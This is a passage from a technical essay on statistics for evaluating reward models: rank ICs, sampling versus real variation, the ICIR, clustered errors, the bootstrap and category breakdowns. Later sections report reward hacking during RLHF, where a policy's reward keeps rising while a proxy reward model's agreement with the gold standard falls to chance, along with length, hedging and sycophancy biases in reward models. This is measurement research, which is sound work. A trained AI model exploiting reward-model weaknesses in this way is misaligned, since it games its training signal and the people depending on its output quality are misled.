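$$\sqrt{0.36 - 0.333} = 0.16.$$

Nearly all the apparent variation in these rank ICs was sampling error. The reward model's expected coefficient differs only moderately between prompts, although a histogram of the rank ICs would run from −1 to 1 and look alarming.

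But this calculation makes an approximation. It uses the sampling variance for a reward model with no skill, which is too large for one that has some, so it subtracts too much. The exact variances from Xu and colleagues' formula show how much difference this makes:

| Underlying correlation | Expected mean rank IC | Sampling variance | Real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
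| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.308 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.261 | 0.32 |

An evaluator can use the observed mean to choose the row. If the mean rank IC is about 0.39, the real standard deviation is closer to 0.32 than to 0.16. This estimate is approximate because prompts that really differ have different sampling variances, and quality may not be normally distributed. Investors can ignore the correction, since an IC of 0.05 barely changes the sampling variance.

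The subtraction also needs many batches. With 1,000 prompts, the observed variance has a standard error of about 0.01, so a remainder of 0.027 probably reflects real variation between batches. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.03, and the remainder could easily be due to chance.

An evaluator with at least eight responses per prompt can avoid the approximation by randomly splitting each prompt's responses into two batches of four, computing a rank IC for each batch, and taking the covariance of the two coefficients across prompts. The sampling errors in the two batches are independent, so only real differences between prompts contribute to the covariance.

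Pairwise comparisons can't separate sampling error from real variation, because the variance of their results depends only on the mean accuracy. The variance is the same whether the reward model is 70% accurate on every prompt or always right on 70% of prompts and always wrong on the rest.

Real variation between batches can occur even if the reward model is equally good on every prompt. The responses to one prompt may be closer in quality than those to another, or the raters may have been less careful.

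The split between sampling error and real variation affects how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. Miller splits the variance of a mean score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and only the second shrinks with more answers per question. In the benchmark above, with an underlying correlation of 0.5 and real variance of 0.10, going from four responses per prompt to 16 on 1,000 prompts lowers the standard error of the mean rank IC from 0.019 to about 0.012. Using 4,000 prompts with four responses each takes the same number of responses and lowers it to 0.0095. More prompts therefore give a more precise mean, though larger batches may still predict selection results better.

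### The ICIR and Grinold's law

The ICIR, the mean rank IC divided by its standard deviation across batches, is closely related to a significance test. For $M$ independent batches, the t-statistic for whether the mean differs from zero is

$$t = \text{ICIR} \times \sqrt{M}.$$

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the earnings signal for 1,000 stocks has a mean IC of 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.132, so its ICIR is 0.07. They calculate that it would take 582 months of data to show at the 5% level that such a signal has a mean IC above zero. It would take only 10 months for a model that combined many signals and had an ICIR of about 0.52.

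The ratio also has a financial meaning. Grinold's law, published in 1989, is the fundamental law of active management without the transfer coefficient, so the information ratio is roughly the IC times the square root of breadth. If breadth is the number of stocks $N$, this is the ICIR for a forecaster whose IC varies only through sampling error, because the standard deviation is then $1/\sqrt{N}$ and

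$$\frac{\mathrm{IC}}{1/\sqrt{N}} = \mathrm{IC}\times\sqrt{N}.$$

Qian and Hua showed in *Active Risk and Information Ratio* (2004) that the assumption fails in practice. They ran 60 stock-picking strategies on the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, over 67 quarters from 1987 to 2003. They used a standard risk model to set each portfolio's target risk at 5% a year, but the actual risk averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1% for the worst strategy. The ICs varied about 1.5 times as much as sampling error alone would produce, and this extra variation accounted for almost all the differences in risk between strategies.

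Qian and Hua therefore replaced Grinold's law with the ICIR itself. Their two detailed examples show how much better the ICIR fits. The figures for Grinold's law are calculated from the average ICs and numbers of stocks that Qian and Hua report.

| Signal | Grinold's law | ICIR | Actual information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit relative to company value | 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Forecast earnings relative to share price | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

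The extra variation also persisted within each strategy. Differences between strategies in the standard deviation of IC in the first half of the data explained 52% of the differences in the second half. When Qian and Hua used the first half to adjust the risk targets, the average risk in the second half was 4.7%, close to the 5% they wanted, compared with 7.6% without the adjustment.

Later work combined sampling error and real variation in one formula. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, derived an information ratio that stops rising as the number of stocks grows. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives their result as

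$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{\mathrm{IC}\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1-\mathrm{IC}^2+N\sigma^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{IC}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1-\mathrm{IC}^2}{N}+\sigma^2}},$$

where IC is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real changes. The second form makes the connection with the subtraction above clear, since the two terms under the root are the sampling variance and the real variance. For a mean IC of 0.05 and a $\sigma$ of 0.05, the formula gives:

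| Stocks | Sampling error only | With real variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 2.74 | 0.94 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.00 |

Adding stocks removes the sampling error but can't raise the ratio above $\mathrm{IC}/\sigma$. Menchero gives another reason to distrust the simple version, which is that breadth equals the number of stocks only if their returns are uncorrelated after allowing for the market. Investors who assume this usually expect too much.

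### Why the ICIR does not carry over

Variation in the IC over time is a risk to an investor because later good months may not recover the money lost in a run of bad ones, and clients may leave before the good months come. Ye (2008), in *How Variation in Signal Quality Affects Performance*, found that managers with a stable IC gain from more freedom to bet against stocks, while those with an unstable IC may do worse with it. An investor also loses money to sampling error, such as a month of bad luck with 500 stocks.

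By contrast, nobody loses anything when a batch of four labelled responses gives an unlucky coefficient. The evaluator drew those four to measure the reward model and could have drawn four others. Prompts also have no order, so there are no runs of consecutive bad results to endure. Dividing by the total standard deviation penalises the reward model for noise caused by the evaluator's choice of batch size.

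The size of this penalty makes the ICIR almost useless for comparing benchmarks. These are the values for two reward models that are equally good on every prompt:

| Responses per prompt | ICIR at an underlying correlation of 0.5 | ICIR at an underlying correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 9.0 |

The weaker reward model has a higher ICIR on batches of 16 than the stronger one has on batches of four. The mean rank IC also changes with batch size, but for the weaker model it rises only from 0.33 to 0.47, while the ICIR rises almost ninefold. Within one benchmark, where every reward model is scored on the same batches, the ICIR is harmless but adds little information beyond the mean rank IC.

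Dividing the mean by the *real* standard deviation, as in the upper limit on an investor's ratio, would remove most of the dependence on batch size. But the real standard deviation is hard to estimate from small batches, and when it is close to zero the ratio becomes very large. It seems better to report the mean rank IC, its standard error and the estimated real standard deviation separately.

In investing, a low IC does more harm in some periods than in others. *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (Nunes, 2026) restates the identity that, for a suitably scaled portfolio, one period's profit equals the Pearson IC times the spread of returns in that period. A low IC therefore does little damage in a month when all stocks perform alike. The gain from best-of-n selection has the same form, so a low rank IC matters little on a prompt whose responses are all about equally good, although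 the ICIR still counts it in full.

### Batches that are not independent

The standard error $\text{SD}/\sqrt{M}$ assumes that the batches are independent. Batches often share something, such as a prompt, a rater or a language model, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

Shared prompts are the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator has 16 responses to each of 250 prompts and splits them into 1,000 batches of four. If $c$ is the correlation between the coefficients of two batches from one prompt, and each prompt supplies $k$ batches, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

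$$1 + (k-1)c.$$

The correlation $c$ is the share of the observed variance that is real. In the example with an observed variance of 0.36 and a real variance of 0.10, $c$ is 0.28. The factor is then 1.83, so the standard error is 35% larger than the simple formula gives.

The difference can be much bigger. Miller measured it for Anthropic's models on three tests with related questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it was 1.62 instead of 0.86. On RACE-H, the correction made only a 10% difference. The correction, called clustered standard errors, multiplies the deviations of every two questions in the same group and adds the products to the variance. For rank ICs, a group could be all the translations of one prompt, or all the turns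 of one conversation.

Batches labeled by the same rater also form a group. If ten people each label 100 prompts, and one of them always prefers long answers, that person's 100 batches share the same error. The evaluator then has to treat each rater's batches as one group, which leaves only ten independent units.

The hardest case is when a single language model writes every response, as in the selection test by Malik and colleagues. This design is reasonable for measuring selection with that model. But with only one group, no formula can estimate how the result would vary with other language models, even with thousands more prompts.

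Dependence *within* a batch also breaks the $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ rule. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies an extreme case, two unrelated quantities that drift up and down over time. Their rank correlation is often large by chance and doesn't shrink with more observations, but the thresholds of the usual tests do shrink. Permutation tests and bootstraps that treat the observations as independent fail in the same way. A reward model batch would resemble this if it contained responses from successive stages of one training run, since scores and labels might both drift for unrelated reasons.

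### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data an evaluator already has. For a mean rank IC, it works like this:

1. Compute the rank IC for each of the $M$ prompts.
2. Draw $M$ prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average their rank ICs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

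Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions, because the ordinary standard error gives the same answer. A bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as recovery, the ICIR or a mixed-prompt rank IC.

The evaluator should draw whole prompts, with all their responses, and never individual responses from a batch. Four draws with replacement from a batch of four responses contain a duplicate 91% of the time. Copies of a response tie in both the scores and the labels, which changes the coefficient even though the reward model is the same.

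The same rule applies to pooled data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for Spearman correlations between reward scores and a measure of writing style, using 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts. Resampling single responses from data like these would ignore the link between the two responses to each prompt. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

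If prompts come in groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups. Investors can use a similar method, the block bootstrap, when neighbouring months resemble each other. It resamples runs of consecutive months. Nunes recommends it alongside standard errors that allow for correlation over time.

### Comparing two reward models

When two reward models score the same responses, the evaluator should subtract one's rank IC from the other's on each prompt and then average the differences. Both models face the same close calls and the same labelling mistakes, so much of the noise cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

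$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(A,B)},$$

where the correlation is between the two models' coefficients across prompts.

Suppose the mean rank ICs are 0.42 and 0.39 on 1,000 prompts with four responses each, and both standard errors are 0.016. Treating the results as unrelated gives a difference of 0.03 with a 95% interval of ±0.045, so either model could be better. If the coefficients have a correlation of 0.7, the interval narrows to ±0.024 and the difference is significant. With equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but that appears to be a slip, since the paper's own formula gives a half.)

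An evaluator can use the same numbers to work out how large a test set must be. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 490 prompts with pairing and 1,600 without. For a difference of 0.02, it requires about 3,100 prompts with pairing and 10,000 without. Ma and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.03 for each reward model's accuracy, based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, and take this as evidence that their rankings are robust. On the rank IC scale the interval is ±0.06, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not models with adjacent ranks.

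A bootstrap can also make the paired comparison, provided each resample contains the same prompts for both models. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples to build a 95% interval for the difference between two evaluators' correlations with human labels. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant.

Comparing many reward models at once increases the chance of a false winner. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, with all six pairs tested at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

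Mandujano Reyes also compared six real language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three afterwards. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 0.016 to 0.013 but didn't change the number of significant pairs, so its benefit can be modest when models get different questions wrong. The same tests apply to reward models, with each prompt's rank IC in place of a question's score. A leaderboard of 24 reward models has 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally good and no correction were applied, about 14 pairs would differ significantly.

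## What the average across batches hides

Two reward models can have the same mean rank IC even if one is mediocre on every prompt and the other is good on most prompts and ranks the rest backwards. Let model A have a true coefficient of 0.30 on every prompt, where "true" means the average over many batches of four responses to that prompt. Model B has a true coefficient of 0.40 on 90% of prompts and −0.60 on the other 10%. Its mean is

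$$0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times (-0.60) = 0.30,$$

the same as A's. But on one prompt in ten, best-of-n selection with B usually does worse than a random pick.

### Two histograms that look alike

Plotting the rank ICs of individual prompts hardly shows the difference when each prompt has only four responses, because sampling error spreads both models' coefficients from −1 to 1. The shares below assume no ties and a probability for each of the 24 possible orders proportional to $e^{\theta\rho}$, with $\theta$ chosen to match the true coefficient.

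| Rank IC on one prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 39% | 42% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 37% | 33% |
| −0.4 to −0.2 | 16% | 14% |
| −1 to −0.6 | 8% | 11% |

About a quarter of each model's coefficients are negative. A's worst results are all due to chance, while a little over half of B's come from prompts that it truly ranks backwards. The histogram does not separate the two kinds. With about 1,000 prompts, subtracting the sampling variance would show that B's coefficients vary more than chance can explain, but not which prompts are responsible. Sixteen responses per prompt would make the prompts that B ranks backwards visible as a hump around −0.6, at four times the labelling cost.

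Averaging by category takes less work. If B's weak prompts are all maths problems, its mean on maths is −0.60 and A's is 0.30. The number of prompts needed to detect a weakness depends on how severe it is. The table gives the number per category for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between A and B at the 5% level. These numbers are for independent results from the two models, and scoring both models on the same prompts would usually take fewer. The last column includes a Bonferroni correction for testing ten categories.

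| B's true coefficient in the category | Testing one category | Testing ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 54 | 91 |
| 0.10 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.40 | 410 | 700 |

The figures in the top row are rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few prompts, but ten prompts per category should be enough to detect a complete reversal. Finding a category where the reward model ranks no better than chance takes closer to 100, and confirming that B is slightly better than A elsewhere takes hundreds.

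The breakdown is useful only with the right categories. If B's weak prompts were spread evenly over ten subjects, every subject would average 0.30 and the breakdown would not reveal the weakness.

### Weak spots by subject and by kind of response

Most benchmarks group their prompts by subject. These are the pairwise accuracies of four reward models on *RMGAP*, which tests whether reward models follow a stated preference:

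| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a verifier | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 66.8% |

The verifier, a general language model that judges responses, has the lowest average of the four. On reasoning (maths and code), it is within 0.2 points of the best model and ahead of the other two, which matters to someone building a coding assistant. The gaps are modest, though, and the table contains no reversal like B's.

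Larger failures appear when researchers group the data by kind of response. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the one that led the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard at the time, on questions with known answers. In one experiment, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one that expressed no doubt.

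Another experiment used school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa performed at chance on the answers of ordinary length but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the incorrect one, which shows the familiar bias toward length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and became less accurate when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

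Neither problem is confined to one subject. Hedged answers occur in medicine, law and history, so a breakdown by subject would show only a small effect in each. In a test set with few hedged answers, the overall mean would barely change either. An evaluator has to look for such cases deliberately, for example by adding a hedge to the best response in each batch and recomputing the rank IC.

Knowing which bias a reward model has is also useful, because some are easier to fix. The researchers found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This greatly reduced the bias, and the same method worked for biases involving length and answer order. It worked much less well for sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user) and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

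### Batches that drop out of the average

A third reward model, C, gives every response the same score on half the prompts and has a rank IC of 0.60 on the other half. The coefficient is undefined when all the scores for a prompt tie. Software that skips undefined values gives C a mean of 0.60, twice that of A and B. Counting the undefined values as zero gives C a mean of 0.30.

Zero is the fairer value when the labels differ. Choosing among C's tied responses would mean picking at random, and a random order has an average rank IC of zero. Skipping those prompts rewards C for giving tied scores to responses it has trouble ranking.

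Deutsch and colleagues showed that tied scores can inflate the average. They took Metric-X, one of the best automatic scorers of machine translation, and sorted its scores into a few equal-width bands, so that translations of similar quality tied. Kendall's tau-b became undefined for many groups of translations, and its average over the remaining groups rose by a wide margin, even though the banded scores contained less information than the originals. Ties can inflate average Pearson's and Spearman's correlations in the same way.

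Counting every undefined batch as zero would also penalise a reward model for tied scores when the human labels tie too, but a rule based on the labels avoids most of this problem. If all the labels in a batch tie, the coefficient is undefined for every reward model, so leaving the batch out treats them all alike. If only the scores tie, the batch counts as zero. A zero is still harsh when the labels differ only slightly, but every reward model whose scores all tie gets the same zero.

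Batches whose labels are all tied can make up most of the data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with eight answers per problem, using a judge built by their company as the reward. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. A mean rank IC would describe only the other 43%, which are not a random sample because the easiest and hardest problems are the most likely to be excluded.

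The judge was less reliable on hard problems. Over the full training set, it slightly underestimated the chance that an answer was correct. In a separate run on problems that the language model mostly failed, its average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Its AUC over all answers was 0.89 in that run, compared with 0.956 on the full set. When the model trained on every problem, it scored about the same on a standard maths test with the judge's scores (76.8%) as with the answer key (76.9%). When it trained on the hard problems, it scored slightly lower with the judge's scores (74.1%) than with the answer key (75.3%), though each method was run only once, so the gap could be chance.

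### How much each batch counts

A mean rank IC normally gives every prompt the same weight. An evaluator who pools all the pairs in a test set instead gives more weight to prompts with more responses, and the effect can be large, since 16 responses make 20 times as many pairs as four. Here is model B's average under several schemes, assuming that its coefficients stay at 0.40 and −0.60 whatever the batch size:

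| Weighting | Responses per weak prompt | Responses per other prompt | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt equally | Any | Any | 0.30 |
| Every pair equally | 2 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Every pair equally | 16 | 4 | −0.29 |
| Two categories equally, weak and other | Any | Any | −0.10 |

Model A gets 0.30 in every row, so B can look better than A, equal to it or much worse, even though B's scores don't change.

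Weighting every prompt equally seems natural for a product that answers one prompt at a time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* does this for its accuracy on pass/fail tasks by sampling five pairs from each prompt, although each prompt has 32 responses and could supply many more. *RMGAP* weights its four subjects equally, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. But few real users ask for all four in equal amounts, so the average doesn't represent what most users would experience.

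### A coefficient that falls during training

Unlike prompts in a fixed test set, batches collected during a training run have an order. B's average of 0.30 could also come from a reward model with a coefficient of 0.40 for the first nine-tenths of training and −0.60 for the last tenth. In that last tenth, training would make the language model's responses worse, and the developer would end up with the model those steps produced.

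Agreement sometimes falls this way in real training runs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model was used in place of human judgement, and a smaller one, trained on its preferences, supplied the reward. They could therefore check the smaller model against the larger one at any point, using responses that the language model was writing at the time.

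As the language model moved away from its starting point, the smaller reward model's accuracy dropped toward 50%, which for pairs means a mean rank IC near zero. The scores it gave kept rising while the standard's scores collapsed. GRPO makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below, and the smaller model put responses on the wrong side of that average more often as training went on.

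Their remedy is to trust some responses less than others. For each response, they calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the response to the other side of the average:

$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{score} - \text{group average score}|}{\lVert \text{features} - \text{group average features} \rVert},$$

where the features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. A response with a small $\Delta$ gets little weight, or even a negative one. With this change, accuracy stayed at around 60%, or a rank IC of 0.20. For the smallest language model, the standard preferred its summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training and 16% before any. It is striking that such a low coefficient was enough, as long as it didn't decay.

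Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the decay happens. Developers fit a reward model to responses from the language model as it was before training. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to those responses differs from the best fit to later ones. Even unlimited data from the starting model doesn't help.

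They propose refitting the reward model to the same labelled pairs during training, with more weight on pairs that the language model has become more likely to write. The weight for responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of a response before or after the change. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text, the original reward model soon became inaccurate, and refitting brought the accuracy back. In the summary task, two refits raised the rate at which a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

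The language model results are weaker evidence for the explanation than they look. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a thousand times more likely counted less than 1% more. They also changed the penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself, so that it used a more recent version. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one refit raised it to 68.6%, and adding two raised it to 71.7%.

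An evaluator who measures a reward model only once, before training, misses any later decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes judges trained to choose the better of two short stories and then used to train story-writing models, with a larger judge as the standard. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before it answers, agreed with the larger judge on 83.2% of a fixed set of pairs, a mean rank IC of 0.66. Yet the larger judge's rating of the writing model trained with this judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

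Before any training on preferences, the same judge agreed with the standard only 60.0% of the time, a rank IC of 0.20. The writer it trained peaked lower than the better judge's writer but was ahead at step 460, with a rating of 542. These ratings also come from a learned judge, which matched the votes of Reddit users on 79% of human-written stories. Nobody knows how well it judges the strange stories that may appear late in training.

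The decline isn't inevitable. When Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with the answer key over 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout training. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and it is harder to impress a judge with a wrong maths answer than with a bad story.

### Whether weak spots predict training results

If training exploits a reward model's weaknesses, the reward model's score in its worst category of prompt should predict the result better than its average score does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested this with the nine reward models and the human votes on the language models trained with them. The researchers scored the reward models on six categories of prompt, including coding, maths and hard prompts. They rescaled the scores in each category to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation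 of 1, so that a low score meant low relative to the other reward models. They then summarised each reward model by a quantile of its category scores, using quantiles from the minimum to the maximum.

For nearly every measure, lower quantiles correlated more strongly with the votes. For pairwise accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the bottom of the quantile range. The researchers suggest that a reward model has to be robust on every kind of input, because the language model can exploit any weak domain during training.

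This explanation fits the paper's experiment rather poorly, since DPO gave the language model no chance to exploit the reward model. A reward model that is weak in one category could still do harm by producing bad training pairs for that kind of prompt.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 also has a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, so it is indistinguishable from the benchmark's overall 0.77. The pattern also does not seem to hold in the other half of the benchmark, which has five pass/fail tasks. Calculated from the published accuracies after the same rescaling, the mean over tasks has a correlation of about 0.55 with the votes, and the minimum only about 0.3. This is largely because InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct response on just 44% of coding pairs, worse than chance, yet the language model trained with it came third of the nine.

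Perhaps the voters asked few questions where code had to pass a strict test. A reward model's weakness in one category matters only if the trained model's users run into it, so the lowest category score is worth reporting but is probably not a good way to rank reward models.

### The case for the average

The mean is much more stable than the minimum. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, model A's mean has a standard error of about 0.017. If the evaluator divides those prompts into ten categories of 100, the standard error in each is about 0.053, and the lowest of the ten will average 0.22 even though A is equally good in all ten. With 20 prompts per category, the lowest will average 0.12. Unlike the mean, the minimum also depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts. It falls as the number of categories rises, so minimums from benchmarks with different categories aren't comparable.

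The average is also the right summary when the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that they are a random sample of what users will ask and no prompt matters more than another. Best-of-n selection is then expected to recover almost the same share of the possible gain with A as with B. Under the usual normal assumptions, A's coefficient implies a recovery of 39% on every prompt. B's coefficients imply 51% on its good prompts and −73% on its weak ones, which averages 38%. A developer who cares only about the average quality of the answers has no reason to prefer A.

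The condition that fails most often is that all errors do equal harm. A wrong dose in a medical answer does more damage than a dull joke, and the tenth where B is weak could contain either kind of error. Shang and colleagues showed that some misrankings hardly matter in reinforcement learning, and they tried to leave the harmless ones out. Their adjusted accuracy doesn't count a misranking as an error if all the responses that should have lost receive scores below the language model's current average.

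In tests that used another reward model as the standard, with 13 reward models and four small language models, even the adjusted accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 with training results. Giving more weight to the responses the language model was most likely to write didn't reliably help. Some errors clearly matter more than others, but nobody has yet found weights good enough to replace the plain average, whose assumption is at least obvious.

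### What to report beside the mean

- **The mean for each category, with its standard error and number of prompts.** This separates A from B. Some categories should be kinds of response, such as hedged or very long answers, because a breakdown by subject would miss the biases that persist in recent reward models.
- **The number of undefined batches, and whether the scores or the labels tied.** Without it, model C's 0.30 can pass for 0.60.
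- **The weighting.** B's average ranges from −0.29 to 0.38 depending on whether prompts, pairs or categories count equally.
- **The coefficient at several points in training, in order, on responses written at the time.** The summarisation experiments show agreement falling to near chance while the reward still rises.
- **The lowest category mean, next to the value that chance alone would produce.** A weak category can supply bad training pairs, but even model A appears to have one when the categories are small.
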